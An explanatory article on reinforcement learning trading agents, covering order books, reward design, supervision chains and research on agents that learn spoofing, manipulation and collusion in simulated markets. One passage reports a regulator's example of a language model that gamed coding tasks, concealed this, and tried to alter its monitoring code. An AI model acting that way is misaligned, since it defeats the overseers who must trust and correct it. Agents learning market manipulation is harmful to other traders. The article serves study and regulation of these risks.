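# Reinforcement learning agents in electronic trading: risks, supervision and handover of control

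## How a reinforcement learning agent trades and who supervises it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for their results and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In electronic markets, banks and academics have applied RL mainly to two jobs. An execution agent splits a large order into small ones to trade it cheaply, often for a client such as a pension fund. A market-making agent continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, and tries to earn the difference between the two prices. Both kinds of agent can send orders faster than a person can read them, and a completed trade is hard to undo. Firms therefore set automatic limits on trading programs and have people supervise them, while exchanges and regulators add limits of their own.

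### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, a list of waiting orders ranked by price and, at each price, by time of arrival. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price its sender will accept. It stays in the book until another trader takes it or the sender cancels it. A market order states only a quantity and trades at once against the best-priced orders on the other side. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) illustrates this with a small book in which an agent has five lots (the smallest tradable units) to sell.

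| Price | Lots waiting to buy | Lots waiting to sell | The agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | | 6 | 2 |
| 102 | | 5 | 2 |
| 101 | | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | | |
| 99 | 4 | | |
| 98 | 6 | | |

Suppose the highest price anyone offers to pay (the best bid) is 100, and the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell (the best ask) is 101. The gap of 1 between them is the spread, and traders use the midpoint, 100.5, as a reference price. A trader who buys at 101 with a market order and immediately sells at 100 loses 1 per lot. A patient trader can earn that 1 if their limit orders fill on both sides, but the orders may not fill.

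Inventory is the position a trader holds and could lose money on. In the example, the agent's inventory is its five unsold lots, which lose value if the price falls before it sells them. Selling them all at once would remove that risk, but the first three lots would fetch 100 each and the last two only 99, for a total of 498, and the best bid would drop to 99. Price movement caused by the agent's own trading is called market impact. It also has an indirect part, because other traders notice the sale and change their orders. Cheridito and Weiss point out that recorded market data cannot reproduce that reaction, so they train their agent in a simulated market whose other participants respond to it.

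### One decision by an execution agent

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025) defines four terms that describe what an RL agent does. The state is the relevant information available to the agent at a given moment, the action is what it can choose to do, the reward is the feedback that guides learning, and the policy is the rule for choosing actions based on states. In the paper's example, an agent has to sell 100,000 shares within an hour. The state includes the shares left, the price, the spread and the minutes remaining; the action is the number of shares to sell now; and the reward is the price received, minus penalties for market impact and inventory risk. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[R₀ + δR₁ + δ²R₂ + …], where the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

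The agent in the small book works in the same way but with finer control. Its state covers the prices and quantities in the book, the latest orders and cancellations, the time left, and the queue position of each of its own orders, which matters because earlier orders at a price trade first. A neural network turns this state into a probability distribution over ways to divide the remaining inventory, and the agent draws one at random from that distribution.

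Suppose it draws 40% for a market order and 20% for each of the prices 101, 102 and 103. With five lots, that means selling two immediately and leaving one at each price. The program has two lots at 102 and two at 103. It cancels the one further back in the queue at each of these prices, then sends a market order for two lots. Those two lots sell at 100, and one lot remains on the bid.

To compute the reward, Cheridito and Weiss take the cash received, subtract what the same lots would have earned at the best bid when the job began, and divide the result by the size of the original order. If that starting bid was also 100, the two lots sold at 100 earn a reward of zero. If a buyer takes the waiting lot at 101 before the next decision, the reward becomes (301 − 300) ÷ 5, or 0.2. Selling everything at once would have earned a reward of (498 − 500) ÷ 5, or −0.4. But waiting can turn out worse,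 because at the deadline the program must sell whatever is left with a market order. If the last three lots then sell for only 98 each, they lower the reward by 1.2.

Many simulated sales train the policy to choose ways of dividing the order that score well in states like the current one. In the simulations, the trained agent beat two simple rules, one that places the whole order at the best ask and waits, and another that offers equal slices at regular intervals.

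### One decision by a market-making agent

An execution agent is told whether to buy or sell and when to finish, whereas a market maker must stand ready to do both, and other traders determine when its inventory grows. Cheridito and Weiss (2026) extend their method to market making in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, again in simulated markets.

In the paper's example, the agent can place up to five lots. If the best bid is again 100 and the best ask 101, the agent might start with one lot to buy at 100, two to buy at 99 and two to sell at 102. It then chooses to spread them out, with one lot to buy at each of 100, 99 and 98, and one to sell at each of 102 and 103. The program moves only two lots, one from 99 to 98 and one from 102 to 103. Each joins the back of the queue at its new price, while the other three lots keep their places.

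Now a market order to sell arrives and fills the agent's buy order, so the agent holds one lot bought at 100. Its reward is the change in its wealth, with inventory valued at the midpoint, minus a charge c for each lot held, all divided by five. If other buyers refill the bid and the midpoint stays at 100.5, the reward is (0.5 − c) ÷ 5. If selling continues and the midpoint falls to 99.5, the reward is (−0.5 − c) ÷ 5. Market makers call the second case adverse selection. Their buy orders tend to fill just before the price falls.

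The charge c encourages the agent to keep its inventory small even when holding more would be profitable on average. Cheridito and Weiss found that it reduces both the variation in profits and the expected profit. The designers therefore partly determine how much risk the agent takes when they set c before training.

### JPMorgan's engine and what followed

*Exploring data with AI* (2018), an article from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, observed that relatively few banks reveal the details of such projects. JPMorgan was a partial exception. *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018) reported that the bank was running the second generation of an RL engine for placing limit orders.

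Bacoyannis and colleagues note that a game of chess lasts about 40 steps and a game of Go about 200, while a trading program that reconsiders its options every second takes 3,600 steps an hour. A single step can consist of several orders with different prices, sizes and types. The bank's team made this manageable by restricting the actions a policy could choose and by arranging policies in a hierarchy. Local policies learned narrow skills, such as how to place an order that should trade at once or one that should wait, each with its own reward and time horizon. Longer-term policies learned how to combine these skills. Bacoyannis and colleagues also valued the hierarchy for supervision, because people can understand separate modules more easily than one large policy. Some regions require trading algorithms to behave predictably and operators to explain them.

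The same paper borrows a legal distinction, relevant to supervision, between actions that are bad in themselves (*malum in se*) and actions that are bad because someone has prohibited them (*malum prohibitum*). An agent can discover that an action is bad in itself because it leads to a poor outcome, as when paying too much for an order lowers the reward. A prohibited action may never lower the reward, and may even raise it, so more experience will not teach the agent to avoid it. Designers have to build the prohibition into the agent or enforce it from outside.

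JPMorgan staff had by then spoken publicly about LOXM, an equities system that the bank reportedly began using in Europe in early 2017 and worldwide at the end of that year, according to FIA. Vacslav Glukhov, a co-author of the 2018 paper, said in a talk reported in Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018) that the system's action was to set an order's size, price and duration. The bank trained it with simulated orders and simulated market impact. A colleague of Glukhov's told the Financial Times, in remarks relayed by Markets Media, that the bank also limited LOXM's trading behaviour while it learned and kept it inside the firm's general risk framework for electronic trading.

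Later disclosures suggest that JPMorgan did not steadily expand its use of RL. In 2019 the bank launched a foreign-exchange tool called DNA, short for deep neural network for algo execution. The tool used simulated data to select an order-placement style and RL to assess individual placement choices, the bank's Chi Nzelu said in The TRADE's *JP Morgan doubles down on machine learning for FX algorithms*. The bank later phased out DNA, citing its complexity and problems with data interpretation, and turned to simpler models that it could explain more easily to clients, according to WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*. Its newer currency algorithm, Adaptive 3.0, adjusts trading speed to market conditions. In an early 2026 promotional interview, The TRADE's *JP Morgan on FX algos, Adaptive 3.0, and the next phase*, staff said they replay past client orders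 at different speeds, typically over the latest six months, to find the speed that worked best. They did not mention RL. These disclosures concern currencies and do not show whether the 2018 engine, or a system derived from it, still places orders.

### How far firms use learning agents

The clearest named example of RL in current client trading is another bank's execution platform, Aiden. Verdict reports that Royal Bank of Canada launched it in 2020 and that it uses deep RL (RL with neural networks). The bank's announcement of a later version, Aiden Arrival, carried by Finextra, mentions more than 300 data inputs and describes the algorithm as working within guardrails. An undated news report, *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, describes a plan to extend the technology from equities to currencies and interest-rate products. The bank's own page, RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, describes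 the system as learning from its experiences in the market. If that means the policy keeps changing in live use, the firm has to supervise a system that may differ from the one it originally tested. The exchange operator Nasdaq also uses RL to set the waiting time for one of its order types.

Aiden and LOXM are both part of larger trading systems. A client or trader decides what to buy or sell, and the learning component decides how to place the orders. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the industry standards body FMSB, likewise describes RL being used to execute orders and adjust client prices, but no fully autonomous use.

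Few figures exist on the use of RL agents in trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, surveyed 728 firms in the third quarter of 2025. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) lists 836 reported uses of AI, including ten in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Firms classed 5% of all uses as highly autonomous, with the human "out of the loop". These figures cover every kind of AI and include projects still in development, so they do not show how many RL agents are in use. The survey may also have missed the firms most likely to use them. It was voluntary and not necessarily representative, as Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* notes. Almost two thirds of respondents had fewer than 50 staff, and only eight came from the Netherlands, home to several large electronic market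 makers. The survey supports the view that AI in core trading is uncommon across ordinary European firms, but it provides little evidence about specialist trading firms.

Research on RL trading continues, some of it with bank support. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025), a paper on RL market making, acknowledges a JPMorgan doctoral scholarship for Konark Jain. Such work is evidence that banks are interested in RL trading, but it doesn't show that they have deployed it.

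Recent headlines about "AI agents" mostly concern a different technology, large language models. ESMA defines AI agents as these models with access to tools, such as the ability to run code, use the internet or perform trades. An RL trading policy like the one described above takes numbers as input, outputs a division of orders and learns from a reward measured in trading results. A language model processes and produces text, and it trades only if someone connects it to software that can send orders. Its developers may also have trained it with RL, but usually to improve its answers or code rather than to lower the cost of selling shares. The two can therefore fail in different ways. For example, a language model can misinterpret a news story, which an execution policy never receives as input.

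Language-model agents have not taken over trading desks either. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in late November that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production. A week earlier, traders in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) said they expected their jobs to last a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

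### The chain of supervision

An order from an RL agent passes through several layers of control, each with different information and different powers to act. The first is the agent's own design, which rules out some orders by limiting the actions the agent can take. Next are the firm's pre-trade controls, which automatically check every order, for example its price or size, before it reaches the market. These controls should run separately from the agent, so that an error in its policy does not also disable them.

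People inside and outside the firm supervise the agent. A trader monitors its orders and results and can change its settings or switch it off. A risk desk watches the firm's combined exposure, which may be dangerous even when each agent is within its own limit. Either may be able to use a kill switch, a function that cancels a system's open orders and stops it sending new ones. Outside the firm, the exchange sees orders from all its members and can reject an order or apply a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses or restricts trading after a large price move. The regulator, which is furthest from individual trades, sets requirements, inspects firms and investigates after something has gone wrong.

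Under EU rules, trading still counts as algorithmic when a human intervenes if an algorithm determines any individual parameter of an order, other than for routing or post-trade processing (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing to help national regulators supervise such trading, with a section on AI. Under the briefing, regulators should assess how firms consider AI in their self-assessments, according to the law firm Linklaters. Compliance staff should have at least a general understanding of how the trading systems work, and firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

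Human supervision also differs in its timing. In the strictest form, a person must approve each action before it happens. UBS chose this form in 2017 for an options-trading tool that was not described as an RL system. FIA reported that the software proposed a strategy and human traders validated it, and that a UBS executive expected it to be several years before the tool could trade alone. This form doesn't suit an agent that acts every second, because a person who needed ten seconds to check each decision would spend ten hours approving one hour of trading. With an execution agent, people can instead approve the large order, its limits and its deadline, and leave the pre-trade controls to check each small order.

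Under monitoring with the power to intervene, the agent trades without asking for approval while a person watches and can stop it. The person depends on alerts because nobody can follow every order. JPMorgan's Reza Gholizadeh told The TRADE that the bank was exploring language-model tools that would alert staff when an order takes longer than expected or costs more than its models predict. The language model would monitor the trading but send no orders.

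A supervisor who reviews trades after they are completed can use evidence that did not exist when the agent acted. Bacoyannis and colleagues observed that a trade that looks bad now can turn out to be excellent by the end of the day. A supervisor who judges each order by its immediate result may therefore stop a sound strategy or approve a poor one. A later reviewer can compare the whole execution with its benchmark and then retrain the agent, tighten its limits or withdraw it, but the completed trades will normally stand.

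## How rewards can teach an agent harmful trading

An RL agent can learn exactly what its designers rewarded and still trade in a way that its firm or a regulator would never accept. This can happen when the reward leaves out something that matters, even if the software has no bugs and the training works. Researchers call this reward misspecification. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, gives the example of an agent whose designers wanted it to win a boat race. The agent ignored the finish line and drove in circles collecting bonuses, because that scored more points.

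### What the reward leaves out

A typical reward for a market-making agent has three terms:

reward = trading profit − trading costs − c × inventory

As before, c is the charge for each lot held. Suppose the agent can choose between two strategies. One quotes prices in all conditions, and the other withdraws its quotes when the market becomes volatile.

| | Always quote | Withdraw when volatile |
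|---|---|---|
| Trading profit on an ordinary day | 14 | 8 |
| Trading costs | 2 | 2 |
| Inventory charge | 2 | 2 |
| Reward on an ordinary day | 10 | 4 |
| Reward on one day in 1,000 | −5,000 | 4 |
| Average daily reward | 4.99 | 4 |

An agent that maximises its expected reward will always quote. If the firm has set aside 3,000 to cover losses, one bad day uses it all, and the chance of at least one bad day in a year of 250 trading days is about 22%. The reward has no term for running out of money. The inventory charge doesn't separate the strategies either, because it is the same for both on an ordinary day.

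Training data can make the comparison worse by leaving out the rare loss. A history of 250 days has a 78% chance of containing no bad day, and the riskier strategy then appears to earn 10 a day. It would appear to earn the same if the rare loss were 20,000, which would make the strategy lose money on average.

Designers can add a penalty for extreme losses to the reward. If the penalty were 0.1% of the loss on the worst day in 1,000, the riskier strategy's average reward would fall to about zero and the agent would choose the other strategy. This only works if training includes such days, so designers may have to simulate them.

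### How an agent can learn to spoof

Spoofing means placing orders without intending them to be filled, in order to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose an agent has stock to sell. If it places large buy orders just below the best bid, demand appears stronger than it is. Programs that predict prices from the balance of waiting buy and sell orders may then raise their own bids. The agent can sell to them at the higher price and cancel its buy orders. Each of these actions is ordinary on its own, since honest traders place and cancel limit orders all day, but the sequence misleads other traders.

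An agent can find this sequence by trial and error. Q-learning, a simple RL method that several of the studies below use, keeps an estimate of how valuable each action is in each state. After every step it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + ρ × best estimate in the next state)

The number α sets how much the latest result counts, and ρ is the discount factor. Suppose that selling at once earns a reward of 0. Placing buy orders first costs 0.01 in fees, but 60% of the time it leads to a state in which selling earns 1, and otherwise selling earns 0. With ρ at 0.95, the estimate for placing the buy orders settles around −0.01 + 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.56. The agent therefore learns to place them, and the calculation does not include the reason the price rose. JPMorgan's designers had such cases in mind when they separated prohibited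 actions from those that an agent learns to avoid by losing money.

### What agents have learned in simulated markets

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presented an early model that used RL to study what encourages traders to spoof. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) points out that this line of work defined the manipulative actions in advance. The agent only had to learn when to use them.

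In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a Q-learning agent to make a profit in a simulated market, and it learned behaviour that resembled spoofing. The market contained 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast traders who used it to predict prices. The agent could buy at the current price, place a large buy order slightly below it, move that order, cancel it, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was its profit minus a small fee for every request to the exchange. After ten simulated days of training, the agent earned on average between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its waiting orders. An honest fixed rule earned $517. A separate program that Byrd had trained to recognise spoofing gave the agent's behaviour an average score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.842 it gave a deliberate spoofing rule.

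Byrd never told the agent to spoof, but the experiment made spoofing easy to find. The agent's six possible actions included every step needed to spoof, and Byrd had checked beforehand that a spoofing rule could use them to make a profit. The ten traders who read the order book kept reacting to misleading orders, whereas real firms might stop. The agent could also reach the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, more than 600 times faster than the quickest of those ten. The study is good evidence that a profit reward can lead to spoofing, but only weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real market.

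Tsaknaki and colleagues studied a different form of manipulation, in which a trader pushes the price up by buying and then sells at the higher price. In their simulated market, a trade's lasting effect on the price grows much more slowly than the trade's size. Buying one unit 20 times raises the price 20 times as much as buying one unit once, but selling 20 units in a single trade lowers it only about 1.35 times as much as selling one. A trader can exploit this difference if the immediate costs of trading are low enough.

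The agent observed only its inventory, the time and the price. After 500 practice rounds it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything on the last one. In 1,000 test rounds it made a statistically significant profit at the two lower levels of volatility. At the middle level it earned more on average than a conventional method that was given the correct form of the market's equations and ten times as much data to estimate their parameters. So an agent might find an opportunity to manipulate the market before its firm knows that the opportunity exists.

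Two details weaken this result. The agent made no significant profit at the highest level of volatility, which Tsaknaki and colleagues derived from real data on Microsoft shares. The pattern also came partly from how they wrote the reward, which favours buying at every step. When they reversed the reward's sign, the agent sold first instead.

The inventory charge can also affect manipulation. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024) found that a market maker's learning algorithm spoofs more often when the market maker tolerates more inventory risk. A likely reason is that misleading orders sometimes fill and leave the agent with a position it did not want. A designer who lowers c to earn more may therefore also encourage spoofing.

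### Training an agent not to spoof

Byrd tested two ways of using the spoofing detector during training. Reward shaping multiplies the profit from a sale by one minus the detector's score, so a profit of $100 with a score of 0.8 counts as $20. Before the agent acts, action reranking adds each possible action to the agent's 19 most recent ones, uses the detector to score the resulting sequence, and makes high-scoring actions less likely. Byrd compared both with an unrestricted agent and with one that could not place waiting orders.

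| Agent in Byrd's simulation | Average daily profit | Detector score | Average daily result of traders who read the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

Both methods cut the detector's score by about 90% or more. They also removed the unrestricted agent's rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when misleading orders were accidentally filled. Byrd concludes that the agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

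The last column casts doubt on this result, because the traders who read the book still lost nearly 50 times as much as they did alongside the agent that could not place waiting orders. Byrd defined spoofing as behaviour with a high detector score, so the agents may have stopped misleading those traders or may have found a way to mislead them that the detector doesn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises.

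The AFM warns that later training can weaken earlier safeguards, so even a successful correction may not last in an agent that keeps learning after its release. In one of its examples, a language model learned to exploit loopholes in programming tasks, then hid what it had done and tried to alter the code that monitored it. Nobody has reported a trading policy doing this, and a policy with only six possible actions would be unable to do so.

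### How agents can learn to collude

Agents at rival firms can also learn to compete less. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth 12 more than its current price, and each unit either one buys raises the price by 1. If each buys four units, the price rises by 8 and each earns 4 per unit, or 16 in total. Neither could earn more by changing only its own order. If each buys only three units, the price rises by 6 and each earns 18. But each has a reason to break this arrangement, because a trader who expects the other to buy three can earn 20.25 by buying 4.5, which cuts the other's profit to 13.5.

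In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) built a simulated market with these incentives. In each period, two Q-learning agents trade a new asset whose value they know in advance. A noise trader buys or sells at random, and another group of investors responds to the price but not to news about the asset's value. A market maker sees the combined orders of the agents and the noise trader and sets the price. Each agent chooses among 15 order sizes and knows only the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. The agents cannot communicate, and each one's reward is its own profit.

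The agents learned to trade less than they would have under competition, and so earned profits above the competitive level. They did this in one of two ways, depending on the market.

When there is little random trading and many investors respond only to the price, the agents learn to punish each other. Early in training they act mostly at random, and large orders look best. Once both regularly place large orders, their profits fall. Occasional experiments then teach them that small orders earn more after a moderate price move. Small orders keep the next price move moderate, so the pattern continues. After a big price move, both agents return to larger orders for about two periods, which makes it costly for either to break the pattern.

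Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by disturbing the market after training. The agents ignored a tiny price shock but traded more aggressively after larger ones. When the researchers removed the previous price from the agents' inputs, the extra profit disappeared. With that price available, profits were about 10% above the competitive level, three quarters of the way from there to the profits of a perfect cartel. In the example above, each trader would earn 17.5 rather than 16.

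When random trading dominates, the agents reach a similar result through a bias in how they learn. A large order sometimes coincides with random orders in the same direction and loses a lot of money. The agent then lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and rarely tries them again, so it doesn't find out that it was unlucky. After a lucky result, the agent repeats the order, and further results correct the estimate. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more, it earned more and its rival did not react. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the punishment strategy.

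Both routes made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. Remedies for one may worsen the other, because limiting an agent's memory can prevent punishment but may strengthen the learning bias.

#### Do real markets meet the conditions?

The simulated market is much simpler than a real one. The agents know the asset's value exactly, a new asset arrives each period, and the statistical rules never change. Collusion also weakened as the number of agents rose from two to nine. Dou and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call for models based on real market data.

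Training time is another obstacle, because the simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision a second during a trading day of six and a half hours, even 20 million periods would take more than three years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their agents in simulated markets, where periods run much faster. But if two firms train their agents separately, the agents can't learn each other's reactions. That makes the punishment strategy less plausible between real firms, though the learning bias could still arise in each agent on its own.

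In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". Brown argues that it means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues state that their agents have no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues partly agree, noting that the learning bias might not count as collusion by the standards of an influential earlier study of pricing algorithms. The choice of word matters a great deal in law, but it doesn't change the effect on prices.

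The AFM describes a similar risk among market makers. An agent may learn that whenever it offers a better price, its competitors do the same, which lowers profits for all the market makers. If all the agents stop offering better prices, spreads stay wide and investors pay more to trade.

### Rules that depend on intent

Under US law, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader placed it intending to cancel it before it could trade. Byrd notes that guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the derivatives regulator, excludes reckless trading. An agent that learned to spoof from a profit reward has no intent in the ordinary sense, and its designers may have wanted honest trading. Byrd concludes that this accidental spoofing may not currently be a violation. Competition law has a similar gap. Dou and colleagues point out that enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared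 intent, and the agents in their study had neither.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation gives more weight to effects. Its ban on manipulation covers "any other behaviour" that sends false or misleading signals, and EU rules on algorithmic trading separately require that algorithms do not behave in unintended ways. A regulator can therefore act against a firm's poor controls without proving that anyone meant to mislead the market. Some harmful strategies may still be lawful. The AFM describes agents that use market patterns, not inside information, to recognise a pension fund's steady buying and learn to buy first, which raises the price the fund pays.

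The proposed answers mostly focus on the firm's conduct rather than the agent's state of mind. In the AFM's view, firms remain fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex. They should also be able to show that safeguards still work after retraining, and keep records of each model version, change to the reward and human intervention. *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, calls existing safeguards obsolete and proposes rules that match the risk of each use and apply from design through to live trading. Byrd suggests that regulators could recommend or require several detectors of harmful behaviour during training, which would make it harder for a firm that ignored their warnings to claim the result was an accident.

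Larger fines would have a less direct effect. In Cartea's (2020) model, a trader weighs the gain from spoofing against the expected fine and stops if the fine is large enough. If spoofing adds $1,000 to a sale and brings a 1% chance of a $200,000 fine, the expected fine is $2,000, so spoofing doesn't pay. A human trader can make that calculation, but an RL agent can't unless its designers include the fine in the reward, because the real penalty would reach the firm long after training. To include it, the designers first need a way to recognise spoofing.

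### Is it enough to watch the orders?

A firm could accept imperfect rewards and rely on surveillance to catch the harmful trading that results. It can link every order to the agent that sent it, and some manipulation follows recognisable patterns. In a test on about 522,000 sequences, Byrd's chosen detector missed only one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alarms. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on real cryptocurrency orders to predict price movements from the size and position of new orders. Such a model could help to flag orders likely to move the price, without any evidence about the sender's purpose.

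Byrd's results probably overstate how well a detector would work in practice, because the training and test examples came from the same hand-written strategy. Byrd also describes earlier work in which researchers trained a spoofing agent to disguise itself as a market maker. The AFM adds that complex algorithms may vary their timing or spread orders across exchanges, so that no single exchange sees the whole pattern.

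When spoofing is rarer, a larger share of alerts are false. About 3% of Byrd's test sequences were spoofing. If the share in real trading were one in 10,000, the same error rates would make roughly two in five alerts false.

Learned collusion is even harder to detect from orders alone, because each agent trades a little less than it could, as a cautious trader would, and nobody observes the competitive price for comparison. Dou and colleagues exposed the punishment strategy by forcing one agent to trade more and watching its rival retaliate. A firm could run this test in a simulator, but it would need a realistic copy of its competitor's agent. The test would also miss the learning bias, because that involves no retaliation.

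Surveillance helps detect known forms of manipulation, but it is a poor substitute for a sound reward, partly because an alert may come only after the harmful trades are complete. The AFM recommends both building safeguards into the agent and monitoring its behaviour in live markets.

### Why the agent may be confident

Some supervision systems transfer control to a person or a simpler program when the agent is too uncertain, which can help in conditions the agent has not seen before. This is much less useful against the failures described here, because the agent may have practised the harmful behaviour thousands of times and can predict its reward accurately. For example, an agent that has learned to spoof can predict the profit correctly without having any information about the rule it is breaking.

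The agent's estimates can also be wrong when its measured uncertainty is low. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, each agent tried every order size about 1.3 million times on average through random exploration alone. An uncertainty measure based on the number of past attempts would be very low, even where the learning bias had distorted the estimates. In the example of the two quoting strategies, a year without a bad day gives the agent 250 results that all favour the dangerous one.

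Some methods train several agents and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. These methods may miss harmful trading if all the agents learned from the same reward in the same simulated market, because they may well all rate spoofing as profitable. A supervisor needs other triggers for these cases, such as a spoofing alert or a loss limit, that do not depend on the agents' own estimates.

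## Why agents that work in testing fail in live markets

An agent can have a sound reward, do well in every test and still lose money in a real market. Its policy learned what works under its training conditions, and live trading changes those conditions. Most tests are backtests, which run a strategy on past data. Paper trading is more realistic because the strategy receives live prices, but it trades with simulated money. In both, the agent usually has no effect on anyone else's behaviour.

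### Training on a market that cannot respond

The simplest simulator replays a record of past prices. If an agent buys 1,000 lots, the next price in the record is unaffected, so the agent can buy 1,000 more without having pushed the price up. Better replays include the order book and remove the lots the agent takes, but the recorded traders still send the same orders they sent on the day. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019), led by JPMorgan's AI researchers, warned that an agent trained this way may learn to exploit price histories that would not exist if the market responded.

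*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) still uses the shortcut of training agents on recorded orders, whose senders never change a price or withdraw in response to the agents. It also omits the trading fees that the venue charges.

Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, measured how trading agents cope when their trades move prices. They trained agents without market impact on a year of data ending in May 2022, then tested them on data from June to December 2022 with simulated impact. They estimated that impact from a short sample of real orders.

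| Annualised return in the test | Meta | Microsoft | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule (no learning) | −7.3% | 10.6% | 15.2% |
| Ordinary RL | 44.8% | −23.5% | −15.5% |
| Robust RL, price shifts in any direction | −5.7% | −15.1% | 1.1% |
| Robust RL, price shifts against the agent's trades | 90.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |

Robust training scores each action by its worst result over a range of possible market responses. In the third row, that range includes implausible responses, such as the price falling because the agent bought. Ma and Huang think this made the agent too cautious. In the last row, they skewed the range towards price rises after the agent buys and price falls after it sells.

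The ordinary agent lost money on two of the three assets, but the test both used a later period and added market impact, so the losses can't be attributed to impact alone. A second experiment isolated impact by comparing the same portfolio with and without it. The difference rose sharply with trading volume for the ordinary agent but stayed small for the robust one, even at about $200 million. This is good evidence that ignoring impact becomes more dangerous as an agent trades more. The evidence for the new training method is weaker because it covers only three assets over six months. On the S&P 500 fund, the momentum rule had a slightly better Sharpe ratio (average return above the cash rate, divided by volatility).

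Ignoring a strategy's own market impact can also lead designers to set position limits too high. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) tested two fixed strategies, neither of them RL, in a simulator based on two years of US share data. Without impact, the slower strategy's profit kept rising as its position limit increased. With impact, its profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain limit.

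Adding price impact to a test helps only if the impact model is roughly right. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) examines how quickly impact grows with order size. Under a common square-root rule, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as much. A model in which impact grows too slowly underestimates the cost of large orders, and even fairly small errors of this kind can lead to losses when the price forecast is accurate.

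Designers can instead fill a simulator with artificial traders that respond to the agent, as Cheridito and Weiss did. Balch and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether such a market is realistic. An agent may exploit behavior that only the simulated traders show, as Byrd's spoofing agent may have done.

Wei, Wang and colleagues at JPMorgan (2019), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Predictions and Control for Limit Order Books*, trained a neural network on historical data to predict how the market would evolve, then used it as a simulator to train a trading agent. They reported that the agent's policy stayed profitable outside the simulator. But historical data may contain few examples of what follows an unusual order, so the network's predictions may be least reliable when a new policy places one.

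### When an agent trades on its own price impact

An agent trained on replayed data learns only from price moves caused by other people's trades. In that data, one rise may often have predicted another. In live trading, the agent's own buying can push the price up, and the agent can wrongly treat that rise as the same signal.

Suppose an agent has learned to buy ten lots whenever the price rises by 1, and proportionally fewer after a smaller rise. In the live market, each lot it buys raises the price by 0.08. The price now goes from 100 to 101 for an unrelated reason. The agent buys ten lots, which raises the price by 0.8. It responds by buying eight more lots, which adds 0.64, then another 6.4 lots, and so on. By the end it has bought 50 lots and pushed the price to 105.

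If the policy buys k lots for each unit of price rise, and each lot raises the price by λ, the total it buys after an initial rise of 1 is:

total = k ÷ (1 − kλ)

Here kλ is 0.8. If it were 1 or more, the purchases would never shrink, and the agent would keep buying until it reached a limit or ran out of money.

While this happens, the agent's accounts show a profit of 100, because it paid an average of 103 per lot for 50 lots and the price is now 105. If half its impact on the price then fades, the price drops to 103, and selling all 50 lots pushes it down to 99. The agent receives an average of 101 per lot and loses 100 in total.

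According to a talk summary from Imperial College London, valuing a position at the midpoint inflates profit by the trader's own price impact, and this extra profit either fades over time or disappears when the position is sold. The problem can affect an RL agent's training as well as its accounts, because a reward that values inventory at the midpoint, like the market maker's in the earlier example, rewards the agent for pushing up the price of what it holds. Retraining on live records may reinforce this behavior, because the records show prices rising after the agent bought.

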